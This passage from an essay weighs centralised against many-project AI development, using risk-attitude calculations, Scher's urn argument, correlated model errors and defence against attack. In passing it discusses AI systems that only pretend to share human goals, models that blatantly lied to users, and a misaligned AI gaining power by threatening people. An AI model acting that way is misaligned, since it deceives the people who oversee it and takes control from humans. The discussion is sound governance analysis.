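Some people who want a central project are not worried about safety. The same paper on safety features quotes a US congressional commission that in 2024 urged a Manhattan Project-style programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

Concern about tyranny can also be a reason for government control of AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold while people's freedom, and perhaps their lives, are at stake. If public ownership made both catastrophes less likely, it would be the dominant policy under either ranking. But most of the risk of extreme power concentration is estimated to involve heads of government, so public ownership might protect people from company owners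 only by giving more power to someone more dangerous.

On the other side, the investor Peter Thiel argues that fear of catastrophe can itself lead to tyranny. In a 2025 interview quoted in d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, he described a "one-world totalitarian state" as another kind of bad singularity, and world government as people's default solution when they fear existential risks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes an essay in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe say AI safety campaigners are unwittingly helping a future Antichrist, who would rule through treaties and harmonised regulation. Lichtenberg objects that this figure looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. Thiel's business interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. 80,000 Hours, which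 has no such interest, also warns that a totalitarian leader could capture institutions built to manage global risks.

Thiel makes a claim about values, that world tyranny is in the same class as extinction, and a claim about probabilities, that safety institutions are likely to lead to tyranny. His argument depends mostly on the second claim. A treaty that limits AI does not have to become a world state, and someone who thinks it is unlikely to become one can share Thiel's horror of tyranny and still support the treaty.

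Some statements are harder to classify. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, supports spreading AI widely because "Concentration of power is the greatest risk." This could mean that tyranny is the worst outcome or that it carries the largest expected loss. If extinction is worth 0, tyranny 40 and flourishing 100, a 10% chance of tyranny lowers expected value by six units, while a 2% chance of extinction lowers it by only two. Tyranny is then the greater risk although extinction is the worse outcome, and a person with these views would move towards favouring concentration if they became more risk-averse. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is similarly less worried about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill each other, which may reflect a judgement about likelihood, badness or both.

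Some opponents of central control appeal to harms other than catastrophe. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that government ownership of important technologies has harmed competition, innovation, speech and freedom, and recommends broad taxes or general regulation instead. These harms would arise even if everything went fairly well, so an expected utility maximiser can count them in full.

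Someone arguing from risk attitude would admit that the other policy has the better average result, but reject it anyway because its worst case is more likely. It is hard to find anyone on either side who admits this. People who talk about the worst case generally also believe that it is likely enough, or bad enough, to make their own policy better on average.

### Losing control without a tyrant

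Diffusion may not protect freedom. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence even if nobody seizes power. As AI systems replace human labour and thinking, companies and governments depend less on people, and voting and consumer choice lose their force. Competition would push each organisation to hand more work and decisions to AI, even if most people disliked the result.

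Suppose that diffusion in the first example also carried an 8% chance of such a future, taken from its chance of flourishing, and that this future would be as bad as lasting tyranny. Both policies would then carry a 10% chance of losing freedom for good. Diffusion would still have twice the risk of extinction, so concentration would dominate it under either ranking. Someone who supports diffusion to avoid permanent domination therefore needs a reason to think that competition between many projects would not produce something equally bad.

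### Slowing down as a third option

Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, takes the dangers of both concentrated and diffuse AI seriously. He thinks that giving everyone their own powerful AI might keep power balanced but would also increase the risk of catastrophe from competition. He would rather pause the development of the most advanced AI, and treats other strategies as fallbacks if no pause happens.

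A pause might make both catastrophes less likely, at the price of delaying AI's benefits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it has a 5% chance of extinction, a 1% chance of tyranny and a 94% chance of a delayed and less valuable form of flourishing. Using the probabilities from the first example for the other two policies, the table shows how much the delayed future must be worth for the pause to be the best of the three:

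| Utility of tyranny | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 81.9 | 66.6 | 53.6 |
| 50 | 89.9 | 81.0 | 73.1 |

In this example, risk aversion supports the same policy whichever catastrophe ranks lower, and its effect is larger than before. If tyranny is at −100 and the delayed future is worth 80, a risk-neutral minister should choose diffusion over the pause, but a minister with k = 2 should choose the pause by a wide margin.

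The 1% chance of tyranny is the weakest assumption, because someone has to enforce a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of AI training runs, track AI chips and prohibit dangerous research. The coalition would have extensive powers over everyone who might want to build the AI, though there would be no joint project to build it. With the delayed future still worth 80, the minister with k = 2 should support the pause only if those powers keep the chance of lasting tyranny below about 4.4%.

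## Whether many AI projects multiply the risk or spread it

The comparisons of concentrated and diffuse development assumed that more projects raise the risk of extinction. People often defend this assumption by arguing that each project is a gamble, so a cautious society should have few of them. Supporters of many projects can also appeal to caution, since cautious investors spread their money over many companies so that no single failure can ruin them. Whether caution favors few AI projects or many depends on how one project's success or failure affects everyone else.

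### Three ways that results can combine

Suppose a project to build advanced AI has an 80% chance of success, which is worth 100, and failure is worth 0. For someone with r(p) = p², the project is worth 0.8² × 100 = 64. A second, independent project with the same odds could change this value in three ways:

- If one failure ruins everything, both projects must succeed. The chance of this is 64%, so two projects are worth 0.64² × 100, or about 41.
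- If each project shapes half of the future, there is a 96% chance of at least 50 and a 64% chance of 100. Two projects are then worth 0.96² × 50 + 0.64² × 50, or about 66.6.
- If one success protects everyone, perhaps because a safe AI can stop a dangerous one, only one project has to succeed. The chance of this is 96%, so two projects are worth 0.96² × 100, or about 92.2.

Adding more projects takes each value further in the same direction:

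| Number of projects | One failure ruins everything | Each shapes an equal share | One success protects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 41.0 | 66.6 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 26.2 | 68.3 | 98.4 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 70.5 | 99.9 |

Attitudes to risk affect the preferred number of projects only when each project determines the value of its own share of the future. Expected utility is then 80 for any number of projects, but a risk-avoidant person prefers many and a risk-inclined person prefers one. If instead one failure ruins everything, or one success protects everyone, the only possible utilities are 0 and 100, so everyone should choose the number of projects that makes 100 most likely.

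This benefit of sharing is small, and competition could easily cancel it. If rivalry makes both projects hurry, each becomes less likely to succeed. The table shows how likely each of two projects must be to succeed for the pair to be as good as a single project with an 80% chance:

| How results combine | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure ruins everything | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
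| Each shapes half | 80% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| One success protects everyone | 55.3% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

For k = 2, a second project that shapes half of the future stops being worthwhile if racing makes each project about two percentage points less safe. If one success protects everyone, racing could make each project more than 20 points less safe and two projects would still be better than one.

The risk also depends on how much the developers differ. If one project has a 95% chance of success and the other 65%, rather than 80% each, the chance that both succeed falls from 64% to 62%, while the chance that at least one does rises from 96% to 98%. A reckless developer is therefore most dangerous when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

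### Buchak on diversification

Buchak's work on charitable giving covers the case where results add up. A donor has $200 to divide between two charities, and each $100 does either one or two units of good, depending on how effective the charity turns out to be. An expected utility maximiser never has to split the money, but a risk-avoidant donor prefers to split it if the charities are equally promising and their successes are not perfectly correlated.

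Suppose each charity has an even chance of being the more effective kind. For k = 2, giving everything to one charity is worth 2.5 units. Splitting the money is worth 2.625 if the charities' results are independent, and 3 if it is certain that exactly one of them is the more effective kind. Splitting can be the better choice even when one charity is slightly worse on average.

Buchak gives three exceptions, each of which has a counterpart in AI:

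- One option may insure against a danger that already exists. A cautious government might put all its money into a project that develops defences against engineered pandemics, even if that leaves it with less variety.
- If background uncertainty is large enough and has the right shape, the option with the higher average can stochastically dominate a split, as in Tarsney's result.
- Other people may already have put enough money into one option. A country whose allies all fund the same approach to AI could then hedge the group's bet by putting all its own money into a different one.

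Ambiguity aversion can also favour diversification, but only when the unknown probabilities constrain each other. Suppose two projects rely on rival theories of how to make AI safe, exactly one of which is correct. The chance that the first theory is correct is between 25% and 75%. Someone with α = 0.25 and k = 1 values either project alone at 37.5. If each project shapes half of the future, the two together are worth 50 for certain.

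An ineffective charity does not undo the work of an effective one. Buchak's result therefore supports having many AI projects only if the successful ones can continue after another fails.

### Drawing from an urn

Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, challenged Davidson and Hadshar, who lean against merging the Western projects, in a comment on their post. He compared building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned AIs, whose goals are compatible with human interests, and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws, and so a higher chance of drawing a misaligned AI. Scher thinks a misaligned AI would do more harm than an aligned one would do good, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it.

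If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI, and one such AI is enough for disaster, two projects create a 9.8% chance of disaster, five create a 22.6% chance and ten create a 40.1% chance. Someone with an exponent of k = 2 gives disaster a weight of 40.1% when there are five projects. In this model, a person with exponent k judges any number of projects as an expected utility maximiser would judge k times as many.

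Scher sums up the argument as a rule: people should take fewer gambles when the losses are very bad. Large losses alone don't support this rule. If each of two projects shaped half of the future, a worse failure would be a reason not to build AI at all, but two projects would still have the same average result as one. The argument also needs the claim that a bad AI can cancel whatever the good ones achieve. If that claim is true, even an expected utility maximiser has reason to want fewer projects.

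Racing is a separate problem that makes this one worse. Developers who hurry put more misaligned balls in the urn, and fear of losing to a rival makes them draw more often. Scher would prefer one tightly controlled process that inspects each AI carefully and uses the aligned ones for safety research, which would improve the odds that later draws are aligned. Such a process would also be easier to stop.

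The same arithmetic applies to theft. In Scher's example, thieves have a 50% chance of stealing the AI from a single central project. With three projects, thieves who have to divide their efforts might have only a 33% chance against each, but they would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. For the three together to be as safe as the central project, each would have to keep its chance of theft to about 21%. Hadshar expects that the US government could give two to five projects very strong security. If so, the chance of theft might be acceptably low with several projects, though a single project would be safer still.

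### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Scher presents the urn as an application of Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if nuclear weapons had needed only common materials and simple equipment, anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states.

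Scher changes Bostrom's urn so that each ball stands for a particular AI system instead of a technology. Two projects using the same technology can then draw different balls, and safety research can change the mixture. Limiting the number of projects does more in this version because it can prevent some draws altogether. In Bostrom's version, if the urn contains a black ball, slowing down may only delay drawing it.

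Bostrom's remedies include extensive surveillance and stronger global government, which, like a single AI project, could make lasting tyranny more likely.

### One good project

Hadshar agreed that the urn argument was important but replied that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe, so a second or third project might be an improvement. She also worried more about a single misaligned AI with no rivals than about misaligned AIs in a world with powerful aligned ones.

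Davidson went further, suggesting that a single responsible company might make the whole group safer. It could find and share a way to align advanced AI, produce convincing evidence that standard training leads AI to seek power, or develop safety practices that rivals could afford to copy. Scher estimated that, if these achievements happened, they would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk. He doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. He also expected that fewer than 500 people, and perhaps nobody, could check a technical argument that a particular AI was safe. Davidson replied that others could rely on the judgement of a regulator or a government safety institute.

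They also disagreed about whether customers would reward the safer company. Davidson thought they would, because customers benefit personally from an AI that does not work against them. Several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and Scher noted in 2025 that many customers, himself included, had switched to those models because they were more capable.

Their disagreement depends on how likely a good project is to save the world from a bad one. If two projects both succeed or both fail, a single project would have had the same result, so the number of projects matters only when one succeeds and the other fails. In that case, a single project would have succeeded half of the time, if it was equally likely to turn out like either. Two projects are therefore better than one if a good project has more than a 50% chance of saving the world from a bad one. This holds for every attitude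 to risk and however closely the projects' failures are correlated, as long as a single project would be as safe as each of the two.

Davidson made a similar comparison with larger numbers. He expected better odds with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with one project that had a 40% chance of solving it. He is right if the two successful projects would hold off the other three more than 40% of the time.

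His answer also depends on how capable AI becomes. He thought a good project would easily outweigh a bad one at late 2024 levels of capability and for a few years afterwards, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons that could end the world. In a later comment, Davidson (apparently the author here too) had become more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

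Preferring two AI projects to both one and six is a consistent position. Suppose each project has an independent 80% chance of success, and either one success is enough to protect everyone or one failure is enough to ruin everything. Two projects are then better than one or six if the probability that one success is enough is between 50% and about 90%. Above that range, six are better than two, because getting at least one success matters more than avoiding every failure.

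### The unilateralist's curse

Scher distinguishes the urn argument from the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. The curse arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each must judge whether it would do more good than harm. The action happens if any one of them thinks it would, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

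Suppose that launching a certain AI would be harmful, and that each of five developers has an independent 16% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them launches it is 58%. If they agreed to follow a majority vote, that chance would fall to about 3%.

The curse comes from differences in what people believe, while the danger in the urn comes from repeated risky actions. If five developers each run a project that they all know has an independent 5% chance of disaster, the combined chance of disaster is 22.6%, even if they voted to go ahead because they think the gamble is worthwhile. Voting corrects mistaken beliefs about the risk of each project, but it doesn't lower that risk.

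Scher notes that the two problems would look much alike if every draw had the same outcome. The second and third launches of an equally dangerous AI would then add no danger, but more developers would still make it more likely that one of them misjudged the danger and launched first.

### Failures that projects share

The calculations with 80% projects assumed that one project's failure says nothing about another's. If both projects use the same flawed method, they may fail together. For k = 2, correlation changes the value of two projects as follows:

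| Correlation between the projects | One failure ruins everything | Each shapes half | One success protects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0 | 66.6 | 92.2 |
| 0.5 | 51.8 | 64.6 | 77.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 66.6 |
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

If two projects' results are perfectly correlated, the two are worth exactly as much as one, however their results combine. Shared failures therefore remove the benefit of spreading the risk, but they also weaken the urn argument, because a second draw that always matches the first adds little danger.

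*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the same problem for safety techniques. If ten techniques each have an independent 10% chance of failing, and disaster requires all of them to fail, the probability of disaster is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, it is 10%. A 1% chance of a flaw that defeats every technique keeps the risk at 1% or more, however many techniques developers add.

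Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current AI train a system on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on the guidance of a weaker supervisor. All three could fail if a system only pretends to share human goals or if its work is as hard to check as to do. They also share two other weaknesses. Training on human ratings could also fail once AI is so capable that people can no longer judge its work, while a sudden jump in abilities could make the other two fail. Companies that rely on these techniques may therefore fail together even if they never share staff or code. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory.

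They recommend prioritizing techniques that fail in different circumstances, even if those techniques are less reliable on their own. Suppose the existing technique fails 10% of the time. A backup that fails 5% of the time, and only when the existing technique also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. A backup that fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing technique, leaves a 2% chance.

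Some direct evidence suggests that different language models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had publicly described a link between the models. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so improving AI systems may not make their failures more independent.

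*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimation and found that the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty estimates from different models were therefore equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not noticeably more alike within model families than between them, so using several suppliers would not have solved the problem. Some differences between models may still help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that a measure of how differently models generate their answers could predict how often they fail together.

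These studies measure wrong answers to questions, not attempts to seize power. Two models can share a false belief because they learned from the same documents, without sharing dangerous goals. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that separate companies produce independent systems.

Even when projects fail in different ways, someone must be able to recognise a success. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the right answer. A majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Davidson's good project faces a similar problem if most of its rivals are wrong in the same way and can outvote or outspend it.

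Having more projects also doesn't necessarily mean trying more methods. Another commenter on the post argued that government funding for nuclear fusion went mainly to one reactor design, the tokamak, for about half a century, and that better designs may have gone undiscovered. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better materials and electronics. A central AI project could likewise focus too narrowly on one method, but it could also fund several different ones, while five competing companies might all copy the most profitable method.

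### Whether defence can keep pace with attack

Whether a good project can save the rest depends mainly on how hard it is to defend against a dangerous AI. Scher expects that superintelligent AI would compress about a century of technological progress into five years and produce many lethal technologies. Aligned AIs would then have to find a defence against each one in time. If ten such technologies arrive and defenders have an independent 95% chance of stopping each, they have about a 60% chance of stopping all ten. With a 99% chance for each, that rises to about 90%. The real chance is unknown because these technologies do not yet exist.

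Scher also cites evidence from ordinary violence. Assassins have killed about 8% of US presidents, and terrorists often succeed in killing people. But these attackers needed to reach only a few victims, while causing extinction would require defeating the defences of every surviving community. Scher accepts that killing everyone with current technology would be very hard, and suggests that an AI could instead gain power by threatening a small number of people. The urn argument is therefore stronger for a permanent loss of human control than for extinction. A risk-avoidant person who ranks extinction as the worst outcome gives the two different weights.

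Hadshar thinks defensive technologies might arrive first, but that governments should prepare in case they don't. Regulators might restrict the most dangerous technologies without limiting the number of projects. Scher thinks most effective defences amount to central control, such as deciding who may train which AI systems and how. Davidson uses "centralised" only for a single project that trains the most advanced models, so they partly disagree about what the word means. Both can support an inspector who can stop a release. If each project has a 20% chance of producing an AI that would cause a disaster, and the inspector catches three quarters of those AIs, four inspected projects carry an 18.5% risk of disaster, slightly less than the 20% risk from one uninspected project.
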